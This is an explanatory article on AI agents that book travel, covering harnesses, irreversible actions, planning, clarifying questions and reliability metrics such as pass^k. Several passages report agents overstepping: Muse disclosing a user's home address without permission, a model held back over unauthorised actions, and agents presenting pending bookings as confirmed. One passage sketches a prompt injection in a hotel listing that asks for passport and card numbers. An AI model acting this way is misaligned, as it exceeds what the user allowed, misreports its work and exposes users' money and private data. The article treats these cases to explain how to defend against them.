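# AI agents that carry out multi-step tasks such as booking travel: reliability, refusals and the risks of real-world actions

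## What these agents are and how they can cause harm

An AI agent is an AI model that chooses and carries out a series of actions in software to reach a goal a user has set. While a chatbot answers a question about a trip with text, an agent can search for the flight, fill in the passenger form, pay for the ticket and email the itinerary to a colleague. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, released an early agent of this kind in January 2025, and by December 2026 several large companies offered agents that book travel.

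Suppose a user in Boston asks for a return flight to Lisbon, leaving 9 March and returning 13 March, and a hotel near the congress centre, for under $1,500 total. The flight costs $780 and the hotel $160 a night. A chatbot can reply with those prices and a link, but an agent may spend the money, and most of what can go wrong follows from that.

### The model, the harness and the loop

A language model takes in text and images and produces text, so it cannot press a button by itself. The ordinary software around the model, called the harness, passes it information and carries out the actions it requests, and can also block them. A tool is one operation that the harness makes available, such as taking a screenshot, searching for flights or charging a card. An agent with a flight-search tool and no means of payment can recommend the wrong fare but can't buy it. A web browser is a far broader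 tool because it gives the agent access to nearly every form a person could fill in.

OpenAI's *Computer use*, a guide for developers, describes the cycle that connects these parts. The developer's program sends the model a task in plain language. The model replies with actions from a short list that includes click, scroll, type, press a key, drag, wait and take a screenshot. The harness executes them in order, captures the screen and sends the new image to the model, which uses it to choose its next actions. The cycle repeats until the model replies without an action.

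When booking the Lisbon flight, the agent might click the departure field and type "Boston" in one turn, open the calendar in the next, and press the airline's payment button in a much later one. A bare harness handles opening the calendar and paying in the same way, as a click at some position on the screen, unless the developer has built in something to distinguish them.

The model can also request several actions in a single turn, whereas OpenAI's older preview version allowed only one. This saves time, but the model doesn't see the screen between the first action and the last. If a cookie notice covers the calendar after the first click, the remaining clicks may land on the notice. Another weakness is that the cycle ends when the model stops requesting actions, even if the user has no ticket. 24matins' *Booking.com lance Lola, son assistant IA pour réserver vos voyages* (2026) mentions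 a failure that fits this description, in which an assistant shows a booking as confirmed while it is still pending.

### Operating the website or calling the booking system

An agent can operate an airline's website as a person would, with screenshots, a pointer and a keyboard, or it can call the airline's booking interface directly. In the second case, the harness sends a message with fixed fields (origin, destination, dates, number of passengers) and gets back a structured reply with a price and a booking status. According to 商傳媒's *Booking.com母公司推AI訂位功能 連競爭對手商品都能代訂* (2026), Vayo, a travel agent program from Booking.com's parent company, orders through suppliers' own systems where it has a connection and otherwise browses their sites.

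An agent that operates the website can use the Lisbon hotel's booking page even if the hotel is small and has never built a connection for outside programs. The drawback is that the model has to read everything from a picture. OpenAI's *Operator System Card* (2025), which covers the tests and safeguards behind the company's first browser agent, reports a test in which Operator had to find the genome of an Ebola virus strain in a public archive and give its first 60 letters. Operator reached the right page in all ten attempts but never gave the right letters. When it had to transfer a long code from one place to another, it almost always read the characters visually instead of copying and pasting them, and it got some of them wrong. GPT-4o, the model underneath Operator, succeeded at creating a Bitcoin wallet 86% of the time, while Operator, working through a desktop screen, succeeded 10%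 of the time.

A travel booking also contains random-looking strings, such as the passport number, card number and airline booking reference. The rates above are nearly two years old, and OpenAI has since trained newer models specifically for this work, so they are not a reliable guide to how a current agent performs. But the underlying problem hasn't entirely gone away, as the developer guide still recommends sending screenshots at full resolution to improve click accuracy.

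A direct call to a supplier's interface avoids the reading problem. The agent sends the date in a date field, and "pending" comes back as a value that the harness can check. This works only where the supplier has opened its interface to the agent's maker. It also doesn't protect against a wrong value, so if the model has settled on the wrong month, the interface will book that month.

In a middle approach, the model writes short scripts that read a page's underlying code as well as its appearance. OpenAI recommends this for longer jobs with loops and conditions, such as comparing thirty hotels on price and distance from the congress centre.

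### From Operator to the agents of 2026

OpenAI released Operator on 23 January 2025 as a research preview for a limited group of users. It worked in a browser and could order groceries, make reservations and buy event tickets. It asked the user to confirm specific actions, such as completing a purchase or sending an email, before taking them. On sites where a mistake could do more damage, such as email services, it paused whenever the user became inactive or left the page. It refused to carry out bank transactions or buy shares.

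The agents that followed in 2026 need much less supervision. Google began a limited test of an agent that books hotels for users in the United States, Corry (2026) reported in August in *Google confirms Agentic hotel booking testing as Booking Holdings consolidates B2B units*. Meta's Muse, a general personal agent, was on the market by late September and could book flights, hotels and events. According to 24matins, its arrival pushed down some travel companies' shares because investors feared that such agents would bypass specialist booking sites.

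On 29 September 2026, OpenAI introduced dots, which *Introducing dots* describes as "always-on agents". Each dot has its own cloud computer and browser, can connect to more than 4,000 apps and works around the clock, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI takes on Meta Muse with always-on Dots agents*. Unlike Operator, which stopped on some sites when the user looked away, a dot carries on between conversations. OpenAI's *Getting started with your dot* explains that users choose what it may do alone and can pause it at any time. Purchases still need the user's approval, and users must change passwords themselves. Since November, dots have also been able to pay through ChatGPT Wallet, at first only for Pro subscribers in the United States (OpenAI, *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet*, 2026). On 2 December, OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* announced dots for subscribers to the cheaper Plus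 plan worldwide.

Two of the new agents specialise in travel. One is Booking.com's Lola, which Dent (2026) covered in *Lola is Booking.com's new AI travel agent* on the same day that dots appeared. Lola works inside a chat, where it asks follow-up questions, shows live prices and can book a hotel, a restaurant table, an activity or a whole trip. It draws on other brands in Booking.com's group, such as Agoda, Priceline and OpenTable, and on outside partners such as SeatGeek and GetYourGuide. The user is in the conversation while this happens, so Lola is more like a human travel agent on the phone than a dot working overnight.

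Vayo is a separate company under Booking Holdings, which owns Booking.com. Vayo (2026) announced its private beta on 14 October, with a planned investment of $100 million from Booking Holdings. Its business idea is that agents built for travel can plan and manage trips better than general assistants can, according to *Booking Holdings unveils AI travel startup Vayo, based in Seattle* (Bishop, 2026). Vayo only planned trips until 17 November, when it began to book flights, hotels and activities itself. It will also book with Booking's competitor Expedia, according to *KI-Agent Vayo bucht Reisen auch beim Booking-Rivalen Expedia* (Seyfferth, 2026). Where a supplier refuses bookings by third parties, Vayo sends the traveller to the supplier's own site to pay, a handover in which the agent gives control to the user for one step.

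### Why a wrong booking differs from a wrong answer

A wrong answer does damage only if somebody acts on it. If a chatbot suggests a hotel in the wrong city, the user still has to open the hotel's site, look at the address and enter a card number, and may notice the mistake at any of these steps. An agent takes these steps for the user, so it may have already paid for the hotel by the time the user reads its summary.

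24matins repeats a law firm's account of an AI concierge that booked a non-refundable hotel in Naples, Florida, for a traveller going to Naples, Italy. The anecdote is second-hand and doesn't show how often such errors happen, but it does show how small they can be. If the AI had only suggested the hotel in text, the mistake would have wasted a few seconds of the traveller's time.

A state-changing action alters something outside the agent, such as by making a payment, sending an email or deleting a file. Searching for flights and reading hotel reviews change nothing important. An irreversible action is a state-changing action that can't be undone, or can be undone only by losing a significant amount of money or time. Booking the wrong hotel at $160 a night is a nuisance if the rate allows free cancellation, but otherwise the user loses money. The button may look the same in either case,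 so a harness that sorts actions by type, such as "click" or "type", won't separate reversible bookings from irreversible ones, which is the distinction that matters most to the user. The agent therefore has to check the cancellation terms before it pays.

A state-changing action can also begin earlier than one might expect. OpenAI tells developers to count typing sensitive data into a web form as sending it, even if nobody presses "submit". Unlike a ticket purchase, which an airline can refund, a disclosure generally can't be undone. TechSpot reported that Muse gave a user's home address to someone on Facebook Marketplace without permission and invited that person to come over.

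### The user, the model and the website

OpenAI sorted the dangers of Operator by who or what is "misaligned", meaning at odds with what the user or other people could reasonably want. The user might ask for something harmful, the model might make a harmful mistake, or the website might be built or altered to work against the visitor.

A malicious user might tell a travel-booking agent to log in to a former partner's airline account and find out which flight that person is taking. The agent would harm a third party by completing the task. The designer's main defence is to have the agent refuse, which is usually possible because the harm is visible in the request itself.

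The Lisbon request contains no such warning, and a model can still get it wrong. Except in leap years, dates in February fall on the same weekdays as in March, so a calendar open to February instead of March looks right at a glance. An agent that clicks 9 and 13 there will buy a flight for the wrong month. It may then look for a hotel to match the flight, and comparing the two bookings would then not reveal the mistake. The system card separates tasks, which are the user's goals, from actions, which are the steps towards them. Mistakes of this sort show up only in the actions, so someone has to check the actions to find them.

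Before adding safeguards, OpenAI ran Operator's model on 100 prompts that resembled the tasks it expected from users, such as purchases and email management. The model made 13 errors that caused some nuisance. A user could have reversed eight of them within a few minutes. The other five were to some degree irreversible or possibly severe: an email to the wrong recipient, two bulk removals of email labels, a medication reminder with the wrong date, and a wrong item in a food order. With only 100 prompts, a count of five is compatible with a true rate anywhere between about 2% and 11%, and OpenAI chose the prompts itself. Newer models have long since overtaken this one, so the list of errors is now more useful than the rate. None of the five required an attacker or an unusual request, and the medication reminder could have done more harm than any of the purchases.

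A hostile website might be a hotel listing whose description tells AI agents that the hotel will hold the room only if they first enter the guest's passport and card numbers on another page. An agent that complies has fallen for a prompt injection, which is text in a web page, email or file that an agent wrongly obeys as if it were the user's instruction. Refusing harmful requests doesn't prevent this, because the user asked for nothing harmful, and neither does reading the page more accurately, because the agent has read the line correctly. The agent needs a rule about whose words count as instructions. OpenAI tells developers that only direct instructions from the user count as permission.

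The division is useful mainly because each source of harm needs its own defence, but real incidents don't always fit it. A hostile page does harm only when the model also makes the mistake of obeying it. "Mistake" also doesn't quite describe some of what agents have done since. Muse gave a buyer the seller's address, which is a sensible way to complete a sale, but the user had not allowed it. OpenAI ran into a related problem in September 2026, when it held back a newer model, GPT-6.1 Astra. According to TechSpot, OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said that the model had become more persistent at completing tasks and that the company had to weigh this against unauthorised actions. A more persistent agent may book the wrong month less often, but it may also be more likely to get the Lisbon trip under $1,500 in a way the user would have forbidden.

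The list also leaves out the company that runs the agent. In an internal experiment, Meta had human contractors handle calls for Muse. One of them made a racist remark during a call, and Meta rolled the experiment back after employees raised concerns about privacy. A user who asks an agent to phone the hotel in Lisbon about a late arrival would probably assume that software makes the call. They would want to know if a stranger was reading the itinerary.

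## Turning a request into steps

The Lisbon request gives the agent two cities, two dates, a neighbourhood and a price limit. A booking needs a particular flight and fare, the passenger's name exactly as it appears in the passport, a check-in date and a card number. The agent has to get the missing details without making any up.

Travel companies describe the same gap. *Seeking Value* (Mills, 2026) quotes Andrew Jordan of Travelport, which connects airlines and hotels to travel agencies, on an assistant asked for a trip to New York: "It can't drop you in Philly and say, well, we're close." Nambi Palanivelu of the IT company Cognizant adds that AI can recommend, but "the system of record has to commit". The system of record is the supplier's own database, which either contains a reservation or doesn't. Both companies sell related services, so they have a reason to stress the difficulty. But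 Mills gives an example that is hard to dispute, a request for a trip "within company policy", which leaves open whose policy applies. Someone flying to a congress in Lisbon may well have an employer with such a policy.

### What the request states and leaves out

The agent can start by listing the user's constraints in a form that software can check. It first needs to turn "near the congress centre" into a maximum distance. *AGIBenchmark* (2026), a set of test tasks for general-purpose agents, includes a rail trip whose hotel must be within 1.5 km, and the agent could use a similar limit for Lisbon as long as it tells the user.

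The harness should store this list outside the conversation, because agents tend to lose track of what users said earlier. *Trip+* (2026) tested travel planning over 153 conversations with 570 user messages and found that agents often failed to carry earlier intentions into later turns. For example, a user who mentions an afternoon meeting on 10 March and then discusses hotels for ten minutes still needs a flight that lands before the meeting.

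The request leaves out the departure airport, the number of travellers, their bags, each traveller's legal name and whether the bookings must be refundable. It also leaves unclear whether the $1,500 has to cover baggage fees and local taxes. The agent can settle some of these details later, but bags and refundability affect the price, so it must at least make assumptions about them to compare offers properly.

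### From search to receipt

The whole booking might then run as follows. "Reading" here covers any step that changes nothing outside the agent.

| Step | What the agent does | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Extract | Lists the constraints and the gaps | Reading |
| Clarify | Asks the user about gaps that matter and states its other assumptions | Reading |
| Search flights | Finds flights for 9 and 13 March, with arrival times | Reading |
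| Search hotels | Finds rooms for the nights the chosen flights require | Reading |
| Compare | Adds up whole trips, including bags, and reads the cancellation terms | Reading |
| Hold | Reserves the fare for a short time, if the airline allows it | State-changing, but usually lapses on its own |
| Reserve the hotel | Books a rate with free cancellation | State-changing, reversible until the deadline |
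| Enter traveller details | Types the name and passport number into the airline's form | State-changing, because it discloses data |
| Pay for the flight | Buys the ticket after the user approves | State-changing, often irreversible |
| Check | Opens both confirmations and compares them with the constraints | Reading |

Two offers for the same room can have different cancellation terms, so the agent has to compare offers and not just hotels. *PriceBench* (2026), a test of hotel-booking agents built on 179 real New York hotels, gives a hotel a new price, room type and cancellation flag each time it appears. It also shows each pair of hotels four times, arranged so that any habit of choosing by position cancels out. A developer can run a similar check by reversing the list of Lisbon hotels and seeing whether the agent still picks the same one.

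### The extra hotel night

The outbound flight leaves Boston on the evening of 9 March and lands in Lisbon on the morning of 10 March, so the traveller needs a room for the nights of 10, 11 and 12 March. Three nights at $160 cost $480, and the $780 flight brings the total to $1,260.

An agent that copies the user's dates into the hotel search will book from 9 March. It pays $640 for four nights, which brings the trip to $1,420. That is under $1,500, so the budget check passes. The check would fail only if the agent booked a fifth night, which would bring the total to $1,580. The user has paid $160 for a night when the room is empty, and the hotel might also treat a guest who doesn't arrive on the first night as a no-show and release the room.

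The check has to compare the two bookings, because each value looks right by itself. The dates come from the user, the hotel is in the right place and the total is within the limit. The check-in date should match the flight's local arrival date, the check-out date should match the date of the return flight, and the number of nights should equal the difference between those dates. Ordinary code in the harness can check this without the model. A traveller who lands at dawn may want to pay for the previous night to have the room ready, but the user should make that choice.

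Developers can write this error into the agent's rules. The planner's instructions in *How Should Planning Agents ReSHAPE Their Search Space?* (2026) require a hotel in the arrival city on every day of travel except the final return day. That works when the traveller lands on the day of departure, but for the Lisbon trip it would require the empty room. The rail task in *AGIBenchmark* has a better test, which separately checks that the hotel covers the right nights and that spending stays within a limit.

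Models are also known to handle timing poorly. *From Feasibility to Desirability* (2026) checked 98 itineraries from each of three models and found that inconsistent travel times were the most common violation. Claude Opus 4.5 averaged about one per itinerary, Gemini 3 Pro about three and GPT-5 about six. These models are about a year old, and a full itinerary has many more times to reconcile than one flight and one hotel. Still, date arithmetic is easy to do in code, so there is little reason to trust a model with it.

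### Choosing each step or planning ahead

An agent can choose each step after seeing the result of the last. This is usually called ReAct, short for "reason and act". In the Lisbon case, the agent searches for flights, sees that the chosen one lands on 10 March, and can then search for hotels from that date. ReAct suits tasks in which each result determines what to do next. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists its weaknesses: the agent doesn't look far ahead, it can get stuck in loops, and the model has to process the entire history at every step, which takes a lot of computation. Because it doesn't look far ahead, a ReAct agent might buy an attractive flight before finding out that no affordable hotel is left.

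The alternative is to write the whole plan first and then carry it out. This takes fewer calls to an expensive model, and independent steps can run at the same time. *Architecting Resilient LLM Agents* (2025) also counts the plan's rigidity as an advantage for predictability and security, because text on a web page is less able to change what the agent does next. But the plan can be wrong from the start. If the agent writes "search for hotels, 9 to 13 March" before it has seen a flight, it locks in the extra night. *Long-Horizon Plan Execution in Large Tool Spaces through Entropy-Guided Branching* (2026) says more generally that fixing actions before any interaction simplifies execution but limits correction along the way.

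Most bookings need a mixture, in which the agent writes an outline and revises it as results arrive. The outline for Lisbon should include the step "book the hotel from the flight's arrival date", which leaves the date open until the agent knows it. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* describes a version in which the agent makes a high-level plan and uses ReAct within each step.

Revising a plan takes extra time, and the new plan may repeat something the agent has already done. If the agent reserves a hotel, changes the flight and then plans again from scratch, it may reserve a second hotel without cancelling the first. The *AGIBenchmark* rail task penalises an agent that ever holds two hotel stays at once, even if it later cancels one. The harness therefore needs to record completed bookings and give the model that record whenever it replans.

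A written plan also doesn't guarantee that the agent will follow it. *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?* (2026) has a separate experimental condition in which the model writes a plan and an ordinary ReAct agent receives it with nothing to enforce it. If a step is required, such as comparing the hotel dates with the flight dates, the harness should block payment until the agent has completed it.

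### The order of the steps

The agent should read before it writes, which here means searching for every part of the trip before booking any part. The sample travel task in *CRM-Agent-Bench* (2026), a test of agents in business software, usefully marks each tool as read or write, but it books the flight before it searches for hotels. If the congress had pushed Lisbon rooms to $250 a night, an agent working in that order would find out that the trip costs $1,530 only after buying the $780 ticket.

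An agent should make refundable bookings before non-refundable ones. If it reserves a hotel with free cancellation and the flight then sells out, the user loses nothing. The user may be left with a flight and nowhere suitable to stay if the agent buys a non-refundable ticket first.

The agent should also secure the scarcest item first, which can conflict with the previous rule. Suppose the only flight that arrives in time has one seat left, at a non-refundable fare, while forty hotels have rooms. A fare hold resolves the conflict if the airline offers one. Otherwise, the agent can reserve a refundable room first, which takes only a minute or two, and then buy the flight. If the user also wants a non-refundable hotel rate, either order carries some risk, and the agent should say so before it buys either.

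Finally, the agent should verify the booking from the confirmation page, not from memory. Its history contains what it meant to book and the price it saw during the search, which may differ from what the supplier recorded. The agent should open both confirmations and read the names, dates, number of nights, total and status, and it shouldn't count "pending" as booked. The rail task in *AGIBenchmark* requires the agent's reported spending to match the real figure to within 0.01, including any fare lost through a cancellation. An agent that reports the $1,260 it planned to spend would fail such a test if it had spent $1,420.

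### When to ask and when to assume

An agent should interrupt the user with a question if the answer would change the booking and the agent can't find it out alone, especially if a wrong guess would be expensive to undo. *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* (2026) describes an agent built on a similar principle. It asks only when it expects the answer to reduce uncertainty about the user's goal and improve its next use of a tool.

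The agent should ask for the traveller's legal name unless the user has already supplied it. OpenAI tells developers that an agent must never guess sensitive data, so it shouldn't turn "Kate" in an email signature into "Katherine" on a ticket. The agent should also ask about refundability, because it can't undo the wrong choice. It probably doesn't need to ask about the airport, since Logan is the obvious choice for Boston. The agent could send one message saying that it assumes one traveller from Logan with a cabin bag and a hotel within 1.5 km, and asking for the passport name and whether the bookings must be refundable.

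Experiments suggest that models don't ask such questions reliably. *AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) took 48 computer tasks, such as transcribing audio and reporting on access logs, and added versions in which the goal, the context or the constraints were vague or missing. It tested five models in four harnesses, for 20,160 runs. With full instructions, 76.5% of runs succeeded. When the goal was missing, agents completed only 13.8% of runs, a failure that a user would at least notice. When the constraints were missing, agents completed 77.5% of runs, about as many as with full instructions, but none of those runs obeyed all the constraints.

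That zero is partly a result of the design, because the agents hadn't seen the rules and the tasks included tempting tools whose use broke them. The agents also rarely asked questions, which matters more for travel. When information was vague or missing, they asked a question in about one in ten runs in three of the four harnesses, and in about one in four runs in the fourth. Huang and colleagues estimated that full answers to the questions agents did ask would raise success from 12.5% to 36.6% when the goal was missing, but only from zero to 3.2% when the constraints were missing. By analogy, a travel-booking agent would probably ask where the user wants to go if the destination were missing, but might never ask whether a non-refundable fare is acceptable. A developer shouldn't rely on the model to ask that question, and can instead have the harness require an answer, or a stated assumption,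 for each important field before it allows a payment.

An agent that doesn't ask for missing details has to fill them in itself. In *How Specific Do I Need to Be?*, Wen, Dong and colleagues (2026) removed details from questions given to three research agents, which search the web and write long reports. The agents' searches then relied less on the user's words and more on what the models had learned in training. Their answers met the user's needs less well but were no worse supported by the sources they cited. Similarly, a travel-booking agent could choose a real hotel and quote the correct price, but the hotel could be far from the congress centre, in a neighbourhood that most visitors like.

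The timing of clarification also matters. In *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026) gave agents missing information at set points during a benchmark of short tool-use tasks and measured the chance that at least one of three attempts succeeded. Without the goal, the chance was 0.40. It rose to 0.78 if the agents learned the goal a tenth of the way through, but only to 0.50 if they learned it at 30%, and by 70% the information no longer helped. Missing inputs, such as which data source to use, lost their value more slowly. The chance was 0.33 without clarification, 0.46 with clarification a tenth of the way through, and 0.36 with clarification at the halfway point. That last gain is small and comes from few tasks, so the evidence that questions about inputs stay useful until halfway is rather weak, while the result for goals is much clearer.

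Gulati and colleagues also let three models decide when to ask questions. GPT-5.2 asked in 52% of sessions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23% and Gemini 3 Flash in none. On average, GPT-5.2 asked its first question 43% of the way through and Claude 50%, too late to help if the instructions left out the goal. The researchers call GPT-5.2 an "over-clarifier", which seems harsh, since every session began with incomplete instructions. All three models now have successors, and training can improve how well agents judge when to ask. *CLEAT* (2026) reports a trained agent that asks a question in response to 85.6% of vague instructions and correctly judges whether one is needed for 84% of all instructions, vague and complete.

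OpenAI's advice to do as much safe work as possible before asking for confirmation is compatible with asking clarifying questions early. The agent needs to know what the user wants before it searches, but it can't ask permission to make a specific payment until it has found the flight.

### TravelPlanner and its successors

*TravelPlanner* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) is a benchmark that researchers still use to test this kind of planning. It has 1,225 requests for trips of three, five or seven days, and six tools that search nearly four million records, including flights, accommodation and restaurants. A plan has to meet the user's explicit demands, such as a budget or room type, and eight common-sense rules, such as including accommodation. Agents write a plan but don't book anything. Human annotators wrote a valid plan for each request, so every request is solvable.

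GPT-4-Turbo, the best model tested with the search tools, met every requirement on 0.6% of the 1,000 test requests, and four other models never did. GPT-4-Turbo passed 63.3% of the individual common-sense checks, but only 2.0% of its plans passed all of them. Even when Xie and colleagues supplied the necessary information and left it only the planning, it succeeded on 4.4% of requests. Agents repeated searches with the wrong date or used one flight number for both directions. They did especially badly on budgets and minimum stays, which depend on several parts of the trip, as the Lisbon hotel dates do.

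Later systems did far better by giving the model less to handle at once. *Large Language Models Can Solve Real-World Planning Rigorously with Formal Verification Tools* (2024) combined GPT-4 with a solver, a program that searches for a combination that meets every formal condition. *TriFlow* (2025) reached 91.1% on *TravelPlanner*'s 180 validation requests by splitting the work into retrieving information, planning, and up to eight rounds of refinement. It used GPT-4o, a model from 2024, so newer models explain little of the improvement. *Decoupled Travel Planning with Behavior Forest* (2026) used separate planners for transport, accommodation, dining and attractions, all sharing one budget, and scored 91.67%, compared with 1.11% for plain ReAct in the same comparison.

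Training also helps agents plan. In *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning for Long-Horizon Tool-Using Agents*, Wu, Sun and colleagues (2026) trained a small model (7 billion parameters) on example trips, then rewarded it for plans that met the constraints. Its success rate on the 1,000 test requests rose from 0.1% to 62.8%, while leading models without this training, such as Kimi-K2.5, scored below 15%.

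These scores show that software can handle a known set of constraints, but *TravelPlanner*'s rules are public and fixed, so developers can build a planner around them. Real travellers don't supply a fixed list of rules. *TREK* (Qi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) is more realistic, with 800 requests, many from travellers whose needs are only partly stated, such as families with children or disabled people. The best of 15 agents, GPT-5.6, got everything right on 46.2% of the solvable trips, and the median agent on 6.6%. GPT-5.6 failed to meet unstated needs on 53.7% of the trips that had them, while its failure rate on every other kind of requirement was at most 13.3%. It also recognised 97% of the impossible requests and named the correct reason, such as a budget below the lowest achievable cost.

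OpenAI has released stronger models since, so 46.2% is probably too low for the best current agents. The score for unstated needs also depends on a fixed table that links each type of traveller to certain facilities, and a real family might disagree with it. More importantly, Qi and colleagues gave their agents tools for searching and submitting a plan but no way to ask the traveller anything. *Beyond Itinerary Planning* (2025) includes conversations in which the agent must draw out the user's preferences, which is closer to what a human travel agent would do on hearing that the traveller uses a wheelchair.

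## Measuring whether the agent succeeds every time

Success rates such as those on *TravelPlanner* measure the share of requests an agent handled correctly, but not whether it would handle the same request correctly again. A model's output is partly random and websites change between visits, so an agent that books the Lisbon trip correctly on Monday may pay for the empty hotel night on Tuesday. Developers have to give the agent each test request several times to find out how often this happens.

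### At least once or every time

Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts at a task succeeds, and pass^k is the chance that all k succeed. If each attempt has the same independent chance p of success, pass@k equals 1 − (1 − p)^k and pass^k equals p^k. Pass@k rises as k grows, while pass^k falls.

Pass@k suits tasks where failed attempts can be discarded, such as writing code that must pass a set of checks. It is a poor measure for travel booking, because a failed attempt may already have bought a ticket. Pass^k, which Shunyu Yao and colleagues introduced in 2024, is closer to what a frequent traveller wants to know.

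A developer doesn't know p and has to estimate both measures from test runs. If c out of n runs of a task succeed, the standard estimate of pass^k is C(c, k) / C(n, k), where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs out of n. This is the share of the possible groups of k runs that contain no failure. The matching estimate of pass@k is 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k).

*AgentWorld* (2026), a framework for testing agents that retrieve information, gives an example with 8 successes in 10 runs. The estimate of pass@8 is 100%, but the estimate of pass^8 is 2.2%, because only one of the 45 ways to choose eight of the ten runs avoids both failures. Yet an agent with a true success rate of 80% would succeed eight times in a row about 17% of the time. The pass^8 formula is right on average over many repetitions of the test, but when n is this close to k, a single run can change the estimate substantially.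 A ninth success would have raised it from 2.2% to 20%. The developer therefore needs many more runs than k.

Putting the observed success rate straight into p^k gives an estimate that is too high on average, as Milletarì and Kundu (2026) explain in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*. The curve of p^k bends upwards, so a lucky set of runs raises the estimate by more than an equally unlucky set lowers it.

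### Two agents with the same average

Suppose agents A and B both succeed in 80% of attempts. Agent A always succeeds on four requests out of five and always fails on the fifth, while agent B has an 80% chance of success on every request. Agent A's pass^5 is 80%, and agent B's is 0.8^5, or about 33%.

Agent A is much easier to deploy. If it always fails on trips for two travellers, the developer will notice this in testing and can send those requests to a person. Agent B's failures follow no such pattern, so the user has to check every booking. Retrying would help agent B, whose pass@5 is almost 100%, but only if the failed attempts did no damage.

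A developer should calculate pass^k for each request and then average the results. Averaging the success rates first and raising 80% to the fifth power would give 33% for both agents in the example, even though their pass^5 scores differ.

Real models differ in this way too. In *One Success Isn't Reliability*, Li, Ko and colleagues (2026) gave agents 507 business tasks, 104 of them in travel and hospitality, and ran each task 20 times. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 58.3% of attempts and Kimi-K3, a model with downloadable weights, in 57.4%, so they look about equally good by average success. But their pass^20 scores were 46.9% and 17.6%. Both scores are somewhat too high because they were calculated by raising each task's success rate to the 20th power, which scores a task with 19 successes in 20 runs as 36% instead of zero. That bias affects both models, though, and is unlikely to explain a gap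 of 29 points.

A single successful run doesn't show whether an agent can complete a task reliably, but even a few repeats can reveal failures. *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026) reports that 24 tasks passed at least once in five repeats, but only 12 of those passed every time.

### How errors compound over a long booking

Booking the Lisbon trip might take 30 steps. If the agent gets each step right 99% of the time and the steps are independent, its chance of getting all 30 right is 0.99^30, or 74%. About one booking in four would contain an error. To get 99% of bookings entirely right, the agent could make only about one error in 3,000 steps.

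Independence here means that an error at one step doesn't change the chance of an error at another. Real bookings don't meet this assumption, because an agent that misreads the month when choosing the flight will probably choose the wrong hotel dates too. When errors cluster like this, the same number of errors affects fewer bookings. With a 1% error rate per step, the chance of an error-free booking could be anywhere from 70%, if no booking contained more than one error, to 99%, if all the errors fell in the same few bookings.

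The calculation also treats every error as final. An agent that clicks the wrong date may notice on the next screen and correct it. If it corrected half of its errors, its chance of a correct booking would rise from 74% to 86%. Correcting an error can be expensive, however, once the agent has paid for something non-refundable.

Agents still often fail to recover from errors. Li and colleagues sorted failed attempts by their most obvious sign of trouble. In 80% of them on average, the agent didn't recover from a tool error, an unmet precondition or a search that found nothing. For GPT-6 Astra, the share was 97%. Some agents carried on as if the failed action had worked. These percentages cover only failed attempts, so they don't show how many errors the agents repaired. A developer can't work out an agent's success rate from its error rate per step, and has to test whole bookings.

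### Four dimensions of reliability

Pass^k counts successes, but users also care what the failures are like. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) borrows ideas from aviation, nuclear power and other fields that manage dangerous failures. It divides reliability into four dimensions with twelve measures in total. The table gives the main formula for each dimension, with 1 as the best score.

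| Dimension | Question | Main formula |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Does the agent get the same result each time? | Average over tasks of (2p − 1)², where p is the success rate on a task |
| Robustness | Does it still succeed when conditions change? | Success rate under changed conditions ÷ normal success rate, up to a maximum of 1 |
| Predictability | Does its stated confidence match its results? | 1 − average of (confidence − result)², where the result is 1 for success and 0 for failure |
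| Safety | How often does it break a rule, and how badly? | 1 − (share of runs with a violation × average severity of those violations) |

By this formula for consistency, agent A scores 1 and agent B scores 0.36. An agent that failed every task would also score 1, because the formula only measures whether the agent gets the same result each time. The full consistency score also covers whether the agent takes similar actions and uses similar amounts of time and money. Consistent use of time and money matters for a budget, but a traveller has little reason to care whether the agent looks at flights or hotels first, and the researchers accept that some users will want to leave the actions out of the score.

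When predictability is scored, an agent that is 90% confident in a booking that turns out to be wrong is penalized 0.81, compared with 0.09 if it had been 30% confident. Confidence scores are useful only if they separate good bookings from bad ones. An agent that is always 80% confident and right 80% of the time doesn't help the user decide which bookings to check.

Rabanser and colleagues averaged consistency, robustness and predictability into one overall score but left out safety, because an average can hide a rare catastrophe. They tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026, and ran each task five times. They also reworded every request in five ways, with typing errors and abbreviations, made tools fail with a probability of 20%, and changed the names and formats the tools used.

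Rabanser and colleagues took the tasks from two benchmarks. τ-bench, where Yao and colleagues introduced pass^k, simulates customer service for an airline and a shop. A second model plays a customer who wants, say, an earlier flight, and the agent has to follow the company's written policy while it looks up and changes records. An attempt succeeds only if the final database matches the correct one, whatever the agent told the customer. In 2025, Cuadron and colleagues found errors in 24 of the 50 airline tasks, including wrong answers and ambiguous instructions, so Rabanser and colleagues used the other 26. They also used 165 questions from the second benchmark, GAIA, which require browsing the web, using files and reasoning in several steps.

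Over 24 months of model releases, overall reliability improved moderately on τ-bench and hardly at all on GAIA. The models generally coped well with failing tools and changed formats. They had more trouble with reworded requests, and the drop in success varied widely between models. A booking agent with this weakness might handle "a return flight from Boston to Lisbon, leaving 9 March and coming back 13 March" but fail on "need bos-lisbon mar 9, back 13th", which a human travel agent would read as the same request.

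The safety results come from the τ-bench tasks, where a language model judged whether agents had made unauthorised changes, got amounts wrong, skipped identity checks or let customers persuade them to break the rules. Wrong charges and refunds were the most common violations. The newest models broke the rules much less often than older ones, and severe violations were rare. Because the results come from only 26 tasks and an automated judge, the ranking of violations is more informative than their exact frequency. The ranking suggests that ordinary code should check the total before an agent pays.

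The small gain in overall reliability needs careful interpretation because the formula for consistency can penalise improvement. An agent that succeeds in 10% of attempts at every task scores 0.64 for consistency. If a better model raises the success rate to 50%, the score falls to zero, even though the user gets five times as many correct bookings. The flat trend therefore means that the models' successes and failures are still hard to predict, not that users see as many failures as they did two years ago.

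### Whether capability makes reliability redundant

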